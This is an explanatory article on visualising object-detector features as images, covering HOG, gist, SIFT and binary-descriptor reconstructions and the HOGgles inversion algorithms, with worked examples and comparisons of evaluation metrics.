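# Visualising object detector features as images, from HOG to convolutional networks

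## What a detector computes and what it means to invert its features

An object detector is a program that finds objects in an image and gives each one a category and a bounding box, the rectangle that encloses it. It first computes a list of numbers from the pixels in each part of the image, called the features (or descriptor) of that part, and then decides from those numbers alone. Feature inversion turns the numbers back into an image so that a person can see what information the detector had. Until about 2013, the leading detectors used a feature designed by hand, the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG). Their successors use features that neural networks learn from data. Inversion works on both kinds, but what it shows about one may not hold for the other.

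*HOGgles* (Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues, 2013) brought inversion to HOG detectors. It starts from a false alarm, a detection where the object is absent. A car detector had given a high score to a patch of sea water in a photograph from a standard test collection. This mistake is harder to explain than the usual errors reported by the detector's builders, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues, in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*. Those errors were confusing horses with cows and cars with buses, and drawing boxes around a cat's face instead of the whole cat.

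Researchers at the time disagreed about what caused such errors. Some blamed the features, some the training set, and, according to Vondrick and colleagues, even more blamed the learning algorithm. Each cause requires a different fix. A detector trained on too few pictures of water needs more of them, and an algorithm that sets poor weights from adequate pictures needs to be replaced. But if the features of this patch resemble those of a car, more pictures and a better algorithm will both help little, and somebody has to design new features. Vondrick and colleagues blamed the features.

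### From pixels to a score

HOG records the direction and strength of brightness changes in each small region of an image. In the version that Felzenszwalb and colleagues used, the program takes each pixel and subtracts its left neighbour from its right one and its upper neighbour from its lower one. These differences form the gradient, an arrow that points towards the brighter side and is longer where the change is steeper. In a colour image, the program keeps only the colour channel with the longest arrow. It then rounds the arrow's direction to one of a few bins. A dark-to-light edge and its light-to-dark reverse share a bin when nine bins cover a half circle, but fall in different bins when eighteen cover the full circle.

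Next the program divides the image into cells of 8 by 8 pixels and makes a histogram of gradient directions for each cell. For each pixel, it adds the length of the gradient to the bin for the gradient's direction, dividing this amount among the four nearest cells and giving more to the closer ones.

The program then normalises each cell's histogram. Every cell sits in four blocks of two by two cells. For each block, the program squares all the entries in the four histograms, adds them up and takes the square root, which measures the gradient energy in that neighbourhood. It divides the cell's histogram by this number and caps the results at 0.2. Nine bins and four blocks give 36 numbers per cell, which is close to the form in which Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced HOG in 2005.

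Felzenszwalb and colleagues added the eighteen-bin histogram, summed each bin over the four blocks, and appended four numbers for the gradient energy around the cell. The resulting descriptor has 9 + 18 + 4 = 31 numbers for a cell of 64 pixels, or 192 values if the image is in colour. It may hold fewer than 31 numbers' worth of information. When they ran a principal component analysis (a search for the few directions in which data vary most) on the 36-number version, eleven components captured essentially all the information. A detector using only those eleven did as well on every category of their 2007 test set.

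To find one category, the detector uses a template: a rectangle of cells with a weight for each number in each cell. It multiplies every feature in a window of the image by its weight and adds up the products,

score(x) = w · f(x)

where x is the window, f(x) its features and w the weights. The program slides the template over all positions, then shrinks the image slightly and repeats, with ten sizes for every halving, so that one fixed template can match both near and distant cars. Windows that score above a threshold become detections.

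The weights come from a support vector machine, a learning algorithm that tries to make windows with the object score high and other windows score low. Background windows vastly outnumber objects, so the training runs in a loop. It fits the weights, searches object-free images for windows that still score too high, adds those to the examples and fits again. The detector that reported a car in the sea had already been retrained in this way on its worst false alarms.

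That detector was the deformable parts model (DPM), which adds several smaller part templates to the whole-object template. The part templates work at twice the resolution and can move. The DPM's score is the whole-object template's score plus, for each part, the score of the best match near the part's usual place, minus a penalty for how far the part has moved.

Neighbouring windows over a single car all tend to score well, but the detector should report the car only once. Non-maximum suppression removes the duplicates by going through the detections from the highest score down and dropping any box that an already accepted box covers by half or more.

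A convolutional neural network (CNN) replaces the hand-written recipe for f with layers of small filters whose weights are learned in training. *Explaining What Machines See* (Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad, 2025) describes R-CNN, an early detector of this kind. R-CNN changed the features but kept much the same last step, in which a linear classifier scores the features of each candidate region.

### Which detections count as correct

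Whether a detection is a false alarm depends on a scoring rule. The usual measure of agreement between two boxes is intersection over union (IoU), the area they share divided by the total area they cover together. On the benchmark that HOG researchers used, a detection needed an IoU above 50% with a true box. If a box of exactly the right size is shifted sideways by half its width, the two boxes share half a box and cover one and a half, so the IoU is one third and the detection fails. False alarms therefore include badly placed boxes on real cars as well as boxes on water, and inversion is more useful for understanding the boxes on water.

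Precision is the fraction of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the fraction of objects that the detector finds. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision. Average precision (AP) summarises the precision over all levels of recall in one number from 0 to 1 (or 0 to 100 in some papers), and its mean over categories is mAP.

Two collections of photographs recur in this literature. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge* (Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues) describes PASCAL VOC, a yearly competition that began in 2005, with annotated images and a standard scoring procedure. The HOG detectors competed on its twenty categories. *Microsoft COCO* (Lin, Maire and colleagues, 2014) introduces COCO, which is much larger, with 2.5 million labelled objects of 91 types in 328,000 images of everyday scenes.

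### Many images, one feature

HOG throws information away, and some of the loss is easy to work out by hand. In a toy version with two pixels and two direction bins, brightness changes only from left to right at pixel A and only from top to bottom at pixel B. The histogram holds the two gradient lengths, and normalisation divides the histogram by its own length.

| Change to the image | Left and right of A | Above and below B | Histogram | Normalised |
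|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50, 80 | 60, 100 | (30, 40) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Add 20 to every pixel | 70, 100 | 80, 120 | (30, 40) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Multiply every pixel by 1.5 | 75, 120 | 90, 150 | (45, 60) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The subtraction removes the added brightness. The added contrast remains after the subtraction, but the division removes it because the histogram's length rises from 50 to 75, by the same factor as its entries. The same holds for any added constant and any positive factor, as long as no pixel reaches pure black or pure white. These steps do not remove a shadow whose edge falls inside the patch, because the edge creates its own gradient.

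The cap at 0.2 loses more information. In the toy case it turns both (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) into (0.2, 0.2), so the result no longer shows which edge was stronger. A real block spreads its energy over 36 entries, so the cap applies less often. The nine-bin histogram is also the same for a photograph and its negative, though the eighteen extra bins in the DPM version do distinguish them.

HOG also discards at least some information about position. A histogram records that a cell contains a vertical edge, but not where in the cell the edge lies. Sharing each pixel among neighbouring cells narrows the possible positions somewhat, because an edge closer to the next cell contributes more to that cell's histogram. In *Visualizing Object Detection Features*, the journal version of the HOGgles work, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2015) recovered several images from the HOG descriptor of a man,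 and his head and an edge in the background move slightly between images.

Two images with the same HOG features can differ in more than lighting. In *Exploring the representation capabilities of the HOG descriptor*, Tatu, Lauze and colleagues (2011) altered a target image until it had the HOG representation of a source image but still looked like itself. This worked when the patches that HOG describes barely overlapped, and it worked less well the more they overlapped. Detectors use overlapping blocks, so the result applies less strongly to them.

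If two windows have identical features, a detector gives them identical scores, whatever its weights and however many images it was trained on. If the features are merely close, the scores under a linear template w differ by w · (f(x₁) − f(x₂)), which is at most the length of w times the distance between the two feature vectors. A learning algorithm can still separate close features by choosing large weights in the right direction, so closeness alone does not show that the features are to blame for an error.

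HOG is useful because it removes small shifts in position and differences in brightness and contrast, which a car detector should ignore. In the sea-water case, it may also have removed information the detector needed to tell water from a car.

### Inversion as a search

Since many images lead to the same features, no formula can run HOG backwards to the one true original. Inversion is instead a search. Given a feature vector φ, find an image x whose own features come close to it:

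x* = argmin ‖f(x) − φ‖²

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, and argmin for the image x that makes the expression smallest. Vondrick and colleagues posed the problem this way in 2013. In the 2015 version, they ask for a set of images that all have features near φ but look different from each other, which fits the many-to-one property better.

The photograph that φ came from brings the expression to zero. So does every other image with the same features, and here the trouble starts. For the toy patch above, the formula cannot choose between the original, the brighter copy and the one with more contrast. With learned features the problem is worse. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, point out that the behaviour of a CNN is in effect unspecified outside the natural images on which it trained, so a search over all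 possible pixel values may well end in something that no camera would ever record. They therefore restrict the search to images that look natural, or as near to that as they can get, by adding a term:

x* = argmin C · ‖f(x) − φ‖² / ‖φ‖² + R(x)

R(x) is the image prior. In their work it consists of simple penalties, including one that discourages speckle by penalising differences between neighbouring pixels. Lowering the constant C gives smoother images that match φ less closely. The prior can also be a dictionary of typical image fragments, which limits the search to combinations of them, or a generative model that can produce only realistic pictures.

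A prior makes the result legible, but it can also add content that isn't in the features. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on images synthesised from neural networks, notes that priors learned from data give the most photorealistic pictures, but that it may be unclear which parts came from the network and which from the prior. If an inversion of the sea-water patch shows a wheel, the features may contain a wheel, or they may contain only a dark curve that a prior fitted to street photographs completed into one.

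Anyone can partly check the picture x* by computing f(x*) and measuring its distance from φ. If the distance is large, the picture is a poor guide to the features, however good it looks. Even when the distance is small, the picture is only one of the images that match φ, and the others may look different. Several inversions of the same φ, preferably under different priors, are therefore more informative than one, because the differences between them show what the features leave undetermined.

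### Activation maximisation and heat maps

Activation maximisation also synthesises an image by optimisation, but it has no source image and no φ to match. It searches for an image that drives one chosen unit or output score as high as possible. Mahendran and Vedaldi treat both methods in one framework and change only the quantity to minimise, which is the distance above for inversion and minus the chosen activation for activation maximisation. The terminology does not reliably distinguish the two methods, because Vondrick and colleagues describe inverting features as visualising them, while *Feature Visualization* uses its title phrase mainly for activation maximisation.

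This small change in the formula produces a different kind of evidence. An inversion's objective has a known best value, zero, and the result can often be compared with a real photograph. Activation maximisation lacks both checks and depends even more on its prior. Without a prior, according to *Feature Visualization*, the search ends in noise and meaningless fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. Applied to the car detector, activation maximisation would produce a pattern with an extreme car score. That pattern might show what the template scores highly, but the search would not use the patch of sea water.

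Heat maps, also called saliency maps or attribution, colour an existing image according to how much each area influenced the output, rather than synthesising a new image. Seyedmomeni and Keyvanrad give them a prominent place among the methods for explaining vision models. *Black-box Explanation of Object Detectors via Saliency Maps* (Petsiuk, Jain and colleagues, 2020) presents D-RISE, a heat-map method for detectors. D-RISE compares detections by both box and category. It needs only the detector's inputs and outputs, not its features, so it works on very different architectures. On the false car, a heat map could mark which stretch of water raised the score, but it would still show the original water, not what the 31 numbers per cell had kept of it.

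## First reconstructions from hand-designed descriptors, 2001–2012

The first people to turn image features back into images worked on scene recognition and image search, not object detection. They wanted to know how much of a photograph could be recovered from a descriptor designed for another purpose.

### A sketch from the gist descriptor

Psychologists use the word "gist" for what a person grasps about a scene at a glance, for instance that it is a street. In *Modeling the Shape of the Scene*, Oliva and Torralba (2001) wanted a program to recognise the gist without first finding any objects. They measured how much fine or coarse pattern ran in each direction in an 8 by 8 grid of overlapping regions of a photograph, then compressed the measurements to fewer than 50 numbers. Their program used those numbers to estimate properties such as how open a scene is. It then used these properties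 to sort natural scenes into four categories and urban scenes into four more, with an average accuracy of 89%.

Vondrick and colleagues mistakenly credit this article with a procedure for recovering images from gist. The procedure is in *Global Depth Perception from Familiar Scene Structure* (Torralba and Oliva, 2001), a memo from December of the same year that used similar features to estimate how far away a scene is.

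The memo's features come from 40 filters, each of which responds to stripes of one direction and one spacing. A filter's response at a point has a magnitude (how strong the stripes are) and a phase (where exactly the light and dark stripes fall). Adding up the responses gives back roughly the original image:

image(x) ≈ Σₖ mₖ(x) · cos θₖ(x)

where mₖ is the magnitude for filter k and θₖ its phase. The descriptor keeps a coarse version of the magnitudes and throws all the phases away, so a reconstruction has to invent them.

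Torralba and Oliva recovered the phases iteratively. Their program combines the stored magnitudes with guessed phases and sums the results into an image. It runs the filters on that image, keeps the measured phases, replaces the measured magnitudes with the stored ones, and repeats. On every image they tried, the result stopped changing after 20 rounds. The method uses hardly any image prior. It finds the phases by requiring all 40 responses to belong to the same image, a condition that most arbitrary sets of phases would violate.

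Torralba and Oliva described the results as sketches, meant to keep the identity of the scene rather than copy it exactly. At the coarsest setting, the texture of a keyboard or a group of trees appears but is poorly placed. Doubling the spatial resolution brings out some of the main lines of the space.

Oliva and Torralba (2006), in *Building the Gist of a Scene*, later used a similar procedure, adjusting white noise until it had the same 100 features as a photograph. When the features averaged over only four large windows, the picture kept the scene's texture and lost its layout, though a viewer could probably still tell a natural scene from a man-made one. These pictures also contain blobs of colour that come from separate measurements of the original photograph, so a blue area at the top makes the picture easier to recognise as a landscape but is not evidence of what the filter features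 capture.

### Rebuilding a photograph from other photographs

The scale-invariant feature transform (SIFT) is closely related to HOG. It also uses histograms of gradient directions, describing a small region of an image with 128 numbers. A HOG detector covers the whole window with a regular grid, but image-search systems typically compute SIFT only at "interest regions" with distinctive contrast.

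In *Reconstructing an image from its local descriptors* (2011), Weinzaepfel, Jégou and Pérez asked whether sharing an image's SIFT descriptors reveals what the image shows. They considered a copyright holder who hires an outside company to search for illegal copies. To avoid handing over the pictures, the owner sends only the descriptors, along with the position, size, orientation and shape of each region.

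Weinzaepfel and colleagues considered it impossible to recover a patch from its descriptor alone, because too many patches share the same numbers. They took the missing pixels from other people's photographs:

1. For each descriptor, the program finds the most similar descriptor in a database and cuts out the elliptical patch that it came from.
2. It warps this patch to fit the place and shape recorded for the region in the unknown image.
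3. It pastes the patches in order from largest to smallest, so that the large ones, which often show stretching, end up underneath. Each new patch gets a smooth colour correction that makes it agree with the existing picture at the border and preserves the detail inside.
4. It fills the remaining holes by interpolating smoothly from their edges. This is usually reasonable because areas without interest regions tend to be plain, like a clear sky.

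Weinzaepfel and colleagues used a database of 1,491 holiday photographs, with 6,756,563 descriptors, to rebuild pictures from a second collection that had no scene in common with the first. They judged the results by eye. Buildings and text came out better than plants and people, and famous monuments were easy to recognise. A viewer could locate cars but not tell their make, and could recognise a person if the face was large enough. Pictures with fewer than about 100 regions generally came out badly.

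This result was enough to show a privacy risk, and researchers were still working on the threat a decade later, in *Analysis and Mitigations of Reverse Engineering Attacks on Local Feature Descriptors* (2021). The result is much weaker evidence of what SIFT retains. SIFT records no colour, yet the program turned a black-and-white photograph into a coloured one, and the dominant colour changed with the database. When the database contained the unknown photograph, the reconstruction was almost perfect outside the interpolated areas. The descriptors had not changed, so the improvement came entirely from the database.

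By a rough calculation, picking one patch out of the database's 6.76 million takes fewer than 23 bits of information, and that is the most a single descriptor can contribute to the picture, apart from the patch's position and shape. Everything else in the patch comes from a holiday photograph in the database. The whole picture is recognisable because thousands of these patches overlap, with more than a hundred regions covering some of the pixels.

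### Solving for the image without a database

d'Angelo, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *From Bits to Images*, made a similar criticism. Everyone already knew that SIFT was good at finding matching patches, they argued, so a reconstruction built on that ability says little about the information in the descriptor. Benchmarks had the same weakness, because they showed where a descriptor did well or badly without showing why. They set out to reconstruct patches with no database at all.

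D'Angelo and colleagues used local binary descriptors, which were becoming popular for image recognition on phones. (Vondrick and colleagues describe this work as inverting local binary patterns, a different descriptor that d'Angelo and colleagues expressly distinguish from their own.) To compute one bit, the program takes the average brightness around two points in a patch, subtracts one from the other and keeps only the sign. Averages of 120 and 60 therefore give the same bit as averages of 61 and 60. The program repeats this for a fixed list of point pairs. With 512 pairs, a patch of 32 by 32 pixels becomes 512 bits, a sixteenth of its original size at 8 bits per pixel.

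Before the program takes the signs, every measurement is a weighted sum of pixels. All of them together amount to multiplying the patch x by a known matrix L. That makes inversion a fairly standard problem in signal recovery:

p̂ = argmin λ‖Lx − p̄‖₁ + ‖Wx‖₁

Here p̄ is the descriptor, and ‖·‖₁ adds up absolute values. The first term penalises patches whose measurements differ from the descriptor. The second term is the image prior. W breaks the patch down into wavelets, which are small wave-like patterns of different sizes, and the prior favours patches that need only a few of them. The constant λ sets the balance between the terms. Pixel values must lie between 0 and 1, and their average must be 0.5. The constraint on the average is arbitrary, but some constraint on overall brightness is needed because a uniformly black patch and a uniformly white one both give measurements of zero.

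d'Angelo and colleagues designed this version for the differences themselves, before the program reduces them to signs. To their surprise it also worked on the bits. They developed a second algorithm specifically for bits, using methods from compressed sensing, a field concerned with recovering signals from very few measurements.

D'Angelo, Alahi and Vandergheynst (2012) were motivated partly by privacy, since a phone that sends descriptors to a server is sending a description of whatever its owner is looking at. Their *Beyond bits* slides also list compression and smart cameras as possible future uses. The reconstructions also helped explain how two popular descriptors work. BRIEF and FREAK differ mainly in which points they compare. Images recovered from BRIEF showed shapes, while those recovered from FREAK showed details, so the researchers suggest a hybrid that would measure both coarse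 and fine structure. The prior used in the reconstructions was so generic that it is hard to see how it could have produced this difference.

### Different images with the same HOG features

While all of these methods try to reconstruct an image that resembles the original, Tatu and colleagues looked for images that don't resemble it but have the same HOG features. They called a set of images that share a descriptor a metameric class. In colour vision, metamers are lights that look identical but have different mixtures of wavelengths.

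They wanted to know how large such a class is and whether all its members show the same kind of object. If some do not, they wanted to know whether those are random-looking images that no camera would produce or could be ordinary photographs. They also asked how often images from two different categories share a HOG representation.

They morphed a target image so that it took on the HOG features of a source image while still looking like itself, and called the result an impostor. The experiment mainly addresses whether such images exist. Impostors became harder to make as the HOG patches overlapped more.

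Some arithmetic suggests why overlap between patches matters. Suppose that each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels and yields 36 numbers. If the patches sit side by side, another image with the same descriptors has to satisfy only 36 conditions for every 256 pixels, so many different images can match. If a new patch starts every 8 pixels, as in a typical HOG detector, there are 36 conditions for every 64 pixels. If one starts every 4 pixels, there are 36 conditions for every 16 pixels. That is more conditions than unknowns, but many of them are redundant, and no amount of overlap can recover the overall brightness. Tatu and colleagues described their work as a step towards a sampling theorem for HOG, a rule for how densely one has to measure an image before the measurements determine it.

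At the spacing that detectors use, there are still more pixels than conditions, so other images with the same features should exist. We cannot tell from the count whether they differ from the original only by small shifts of an edge or show something else entirely.

This limits how far an inversion can be read as "what the detector sees". Suppose the source image is a car, the target is a stretch of water, and the morphing succeeds perfectly. The car and the morphed image, which looks like water, then have the same features φ, so the detector gives them the same score. A program that inverts φ might still return the car. If it does, that result comes from the program's prior or from where its search started, not from the detector.

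How misleading a single inversion is depends on the answers to Tatu and colleagues' questions. If every image with features φ looks much the same, one inversion represents them all well. If the others look like noise, a prior that favours natural images can safely exclude them, since detectors run on photographs. But if φ also fits ordinary photographs of other things, a single inversion hides an ambiguity that might be causing the detector's errors. We cannot tell from the morphing experiment how common this is, because an optimiser built the impostors, and images like them may never turn up in a photo collection.

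If an inversion's features exactly match those of the original image, the safest reading is that this detector could not distinguish the two images. This is a weaker claim than saying the inversion shows "what the detector sees", but it is still useful, and it holds even if other images have the same features.

Weinzaepfel and colleagues could recover recognisable scenes from gradient histograms even though such histograms also admit impostors. Their database contained only real photographs, so a carefully constructed impostor was an unlikely result. Their interest regions also overlapped heavily in textured areas, and heavy overlap made impostors harder to construct for HOG.

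### Why these methods did not explain detection errors

In the gist memo, Torralba and Oliva used their features to predict how large people's heads should appear in a scene, so that a detector could search fewer sizes. The prediction was within a factor of two in 83% of the scenes they tested. They did not use the sketches for this. The work on SIFT and binary descriptors concerned matching, which does not involve predicting an object's category or bounding box.

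These researchers judged a reconstruction by how closely it resembled the original photograph, a standard that was also unsuited to explaining a detector's mistakes. By that standard, a good reconstruction of the sea water that the DPM mistook for a car would show sea water, leaving the mistake unexplained. If the database contained the photograph, the method of Weinzaepfel and colleagues would return the water almost perfectly, however car-like its features were. To explain the false alarm, somebody had to invert the features a trained detector used in windows it got wrong, and see whether the result looked like the object the detector had reported.

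Tatu and colleagues studied HOG and asked about object categories, but they used pairs of images they had matched themselves, none of which were a detector's mistakes. D'Angelo and colleagues developed a method that had the advantage of a generic prior, but they thought the method was very unlikely to extend to SIFT, whose histograms, like HOG's, lose the exact position of each gradient.

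## Turning HOG features back into images, 2012–2013

By 2012, researchers who worked with HOG detectors could already view HOG features as HOG glyphs, diagrams with short white strokes in each cell that show the directions of the edges there. According to Vondrick and colleagues, nearly every recent paper on object detection included glyphs, and researchers studied them every day. But a glyph only displays the feature values, so the viewer has to join the strokes from dozens of cells into a shape. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) proposed recovering an ordinary-looking image from the same values and showing people that instead.

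Vondrick and colleagues began by searching directly for an image x whose features f(x) are as close as possible to a given feature vector φ. They estimated numerically how changing the pixels would affect the distance between f(x) and φ, and altered the image to reduce it. The results were poor. They thought this was probably because HOG is very sensitive to noise and the search has many local minima, which are images that no small change improves even though much better ones exist.

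They then developed four other algorithms. Each uses its own image prior, some knowledge of what photographs look like, to narrow the search.

### Averaging poor matches

The simplest algorithm builds an object detector for a single patch, runs it over a large collection of photographs and averages the patches that score highest.

Building a new detector for every patch would be slow with a support vector machine, which has to search through background images for its worst mistakes. Hariharan, Malik and Ramanan, in *Discriminative Decorrelation for Clustering and Classification*, showed that a much older technique, linear discriminant analysis (LDA), makes training almost trivial at little or no cost in performance. It needs the average feature vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how strongly each pair of numbers in the feature tends to rise and fall together. A program can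 compute both once and reuse them. The weights of a detector with φ as its only example, or "exemplar", are then

w = Σ⁻¹(φ − μ)

Subtracting μ leaves how this patch differs from an average one. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives less weight to common combinations. Suppose a feature has two numbers, each with variance 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise together. If both are one unit above average, the weights are about (0.56, 0.56). If the first is one unit above and the second one unit below, the weights are (5, −5), nine times as large, because that combination is rare and does more to distinguish the patch.

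The program scores every window in the collection with w, takes the top K windows z₁ to z_K, and averages their pixels:

x̂ = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_K) / K

In the examples from 2012, K is 100. Nearly all the matches are wrong. For example, bottles match a ship's smokestack, and hands match a bird's wings. In MIT News' *Teaching computers to see*, Vondrick explained that the detector is too weak to find good matches, but that averaging the best ones still gives a fairly good reconstruction. The matches have edges in roughly the same places, so those edges remain visible after averaging, while the rest of their content differs and fades towards grey.

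This method resembles the way Weinzaepfel and colleagues rebuilt photographs from SIFT descriptors, except that they pasted in the single best match for each region. When Vondrick and colleagues tested their version, they removed every photograph of the patch's own category from the collection, so the method could not rebuild a ship from pictures of other ships. Its main drawback is the amount of computation, since every inversion requires running a detector over the whole collection.

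### Ridge regression

The next algorithm treats the pixels X and the features Φ as parts of one long random vector with a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Given φ, it returns the most likely image:

x̂ = argmax P(X = x | Φ = φ) = μ_X + Σ_XΦ Σ_ΦΦ⁻¹ (φ − μ_Φ)

Here μ_X and μ_Φ are the average image and the average feature, Σ_XΦ holds the covariances between pixels and features, and Σ_ΦΦ holds those among the features. With one pixel and one feature number, this would be a regression line whose slope is the covariance divided by the feature's variance. The program also adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, which would otherwise have no inverse. This addition makes the method *ridge* regression.

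The researchers estimated all these quantities from a large database. They assumed that the covariance between two places depends only on their relative position, so the same statistics work for patches of any size. Once these estimates are made, inverting a feature takes one matrix multiplication and less than a second.

The pictures are blurry because the algorithm returns an average of the images that could have produced φ. Its result is the most likely image under a Gaussian, which is also the Gaussian's average. HOG does not record exactly where in a cell an edge lies, so the average contains the edge in every position it might have had, which leaves only the coarse pattern of light and dark.

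### Direct optimisation

The third algorithm returns to the original search but restricts the images it may consider. It builds each image as a weighted sum of basis patterns, the columns of a matrix U, and searches for the weights ρ:

x̂ = Uρ*, where ρ* = argmin ‖f(Uρ) − φ‖²

The patterns, which look like small patches of stripes, come from a principal component analysis of photographs. The researchers computed them at several sizes and copied the smaller ones to different positions. The program improves one weight at a time and restarts from random values to avoid getting stuck in a poor local minimum.

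In the 2012 version, the search started from a ridge regression picture and only had to add the missing fine detail. In the formula published in 2013, the search covers the whole image. Both versions are slow because the program has to compute HOG on many candidate images. The other three algorithms never compute HOG on the images they produce, so they don't check whether those images have features close to φ.

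### Paired dictionaries

The fourth algorithm is the one that Vondrick and colleagues recommended and used for the rest of their work. It uses two dictionaries with the same number of entries, called atoms. Each atom in U is a small image, and the atom with the same number in V is a piece of HOG feature. MIT News gives an example of a HOG atom whose top half holds diagonal gradients and whose bottom half holds horizontal ones. The algorithm assumes that a single list of coefficients α describes both an image and its features:

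x = Uα and φ = Vα

To invert a feature, the program finds coefficients that rebuild φ from the HOG atoms, then applies the same coefficients to the image atoms:

x̂ = Uα*, where α* = argmin ‖Vα − φ‖², with ‖α‖₁ ≤ λ

Limiting ‖α‖₁, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, makes α sparse. Most coefficients are exactly zero, so the picture uses only a few atoms.

The 2015 version replaces the limit with a penalty, which makes a small case easy to work out by hand. Take two atoms and let V be the 2 by 2 identity matrix, so that the first HOG atom is (1, 0) and the second is (0, 1). Let the feature be φ = (0.9, 0.1) and the penalty weight 0.2. The program minimises

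(α₁ − 0.9)² + (α₂ − 0.1)² + 0.2(|α₁| + |α₂|)

The two coefficients do not affect each other here, so each can be solved separately. For a positive α₁, the slope is 2(α₁ − 0.9) + 0.2, which is zero at α₁ = 0.8. The same calculation for α₂ gives exactly 0. The solution is therefore α* = (0.8, 0), and the picture is 0.8 times the first image atom. If the first atom shows a vertical edge and the second a horizontal one, the picture shows a slightly weakened vertical edge and no horizontal edge. Matching φ perfectly with (0.9, 0.1) would give a penalty of 0.20, while (0.8, 0) gives a penalty of 0.16 and a mismatch of 0.02, for a total of 0.18.

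Vondrick and colleagues found that penalising the squares of the coefficients instead tends to give blurrier images. In the toy case, a squared penalty with weight 0.125 gives about (0.8, 0.09), which leaves a faint horizontal edge in the picture. The difference matters more when two HOG atoms are nearly identical but their image atoms show an edge in different places. If the coefficients must total 0.8, using 0.4 of each atom instead of 0.8 of one reduces the sum of squares from 0.64 to 0.32, so a squared penalty favours a double, blurred edge. The sum of absolute values is 0.8 either way, so using only the atom that fits slightly better doesn't increase that penalty. This produces a sharp edge, though it may be in the wrong place.

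#### Learning the atoms

The program learns the atoms from about a million photograph patches xᵢ and their HOG features:

minimise over U, V and α: Σᵢ ( ‖xᵢ − Uαᵢ‖² + ‖f(xᵢ) − Vαᵢ‖² ), with ‖αᵢ‖₁ ≤ λ

The entries of U and V must also stay within bounds. Otherwise, enormous atoms with tiny coefficients could get around the limit on α. Stacking each patch and its features into a single vector, and U and V into a single matrix, turns this into a standard dictionary learning problem, which existing software can typically solve in a few hours. The researchers took the idea from super-resolution, the task of making small images larger and sharper.

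Learning is only practical for small patches, so each of the roughly 1,000 atoms covers 5 by 5 cells. At 31 numbers per cell, a patch has 775 numbers, fewer than there are atoms, so many combinations of atoms can fit the same feature. The preference for sparse combinations therefore strongly affects the resulting picture. For a larger template, the program inverts every 5 by 5 block separately and averages the results where they overlap. A 10 by 10 template contains 36 such blocks, and a cell near its centre belongs to 25 of them. An inversion takes a second or two on a desktop computer.

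Learning the dictionaries was less important than one might expect. Vondrick and colleagues also tried filling them with randomly chosen training patches and their features, and the results were noticeably worse but still reasonable. In that version each picture is a weighted sum of patches from the training photographs, so the method is closer to the database approach of 2011 than it appears from the formulas.

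The assumption of shared coefficients can only be approximately true. Doubling α doubles both the contrast of the image Uα and the predicted feature Vα, but real HOG features hardly change when the contrast doubles, because they are normalised.

### Matching pixels and recognising objects

Vondrick and colleagues compared the algorithms on windows around objects in PASCAL VOC 2011. They trained on the training photographs and tested on the validation photographs. They measured how closely each inversion matched the original pixels and whether people could tell what it showed.

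For the pixel test, they used normalised cross-correlation. This subtracts each image's average brightness, multiplies the two images pixel by pixel, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two resulting brightness vectors. Identical images score 1, and changes in overall brightness or contrast don't affect the score. This makes it a fair way to score an inversion, since HOG discards that information.

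In the recognition test, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, assigned inversions of 2,000 windows to the 20 PASCAL categories. Three people saw each window. Workers had to take a training course and pass an exam first. Other workers, and PhD students in computer vision at MIT, did the same task with HOG glyphs. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

| Picture | Pixel match | Share recognised |
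|---|---|---|
| Exemplar LDA (averaged matches) | 0.671 | 0.282 |
| Ridge regression | 0.656 | 0.258 |
| Paired dictionary | 0.637 | 0.383 |
| Direct optimisation | 0.620 | 0.355 |
| HOG glyph | not tested | 0.191 |
| HOG glyph, seen by PhD students | not tested | 0.233 |

People recognised twice as many objects from the paired dictionary as from the glyph, which Vondrick and colleagues described in their conference talk as "2x more intuitive". Workers were also slowest with the glyphs. The students' experience helped them only a little, and they did worse with glyphs than untrained workers did with any of the four kinds of inversion. The students did not classify inversions, so the test did not measure how well experts would do with them. Even with the best pictures, people were wrong more than 60% of the time.

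The program receives only φ from the photograph, so if people recognise objects in the inversions more often than chance, the information must have come through the features. A score of 0.383 is therefore a lower limit on how well one can identify these objects from HOG. Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, described a similar use to MIT News, in which a researcher whose system fails can invert the features to see "whether the computer even had any chance". A low score is harder to interpret, because the algorithm may have lost information that the features contained.

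Neither test measured how close the features of the inversion are to φ, even though the problem was originally posed as finding an image with matching features. In the closest experiment, the researchers computed HOG features on an inversion and inverted those features. The second picture had lost a little more fine detail but looked much like the first. This is reassuring, but they judged the similarity by eye, and a prior strong enough to give every picture the same look would also make repeated inversions agree.

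### Why the two rankings differ

Exemplar LDA and ridge regression score highest on the pixel test but lowest of the inversion methods on the recognition test. Both produce blurry averages. The paired dictionary and direct optimisation produce sharper pictures, and people recognise more in them. On both tests, exemplar LDA beats ridge regression and the paired dictionary beats direct optimisation.

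A measure of pixel error rewards blur when the position of an edge is uncertain. For example, a strip of eight pixels might be all black except for one white pixel among the middle four, with the same HOG features for all four positions. One algorithm picks a position at random and draws a sharp white pixel there. Another draws the average, which is four grey pixels at a quarter of full brightness.

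The sharp picture scores 1 when its position is right, which happens a quarter of the time, and −0.14 when it is wrong, so its average score is about 0.14. The grey picture scores 0.38 every time. The grey picture is therefore better by this measure, although only the sharp one looks like the original. If the white pixel is part of the outline of a sheep, a viewer will mind if the outline is lost to blurring, but not if the pixel is two pixels too far to the left.

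The conflict also arises outside HOG. In *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2018) proved that as the average error of restored images approaches its minimum, the images must become easier to tell from real photographs. Their theorem explains why an algorithm that minimises pixel error should not be expected to produce the most natural pictures. It does not predict the scores in the recognition test, because naming an object is a different task from spotting a restored image.

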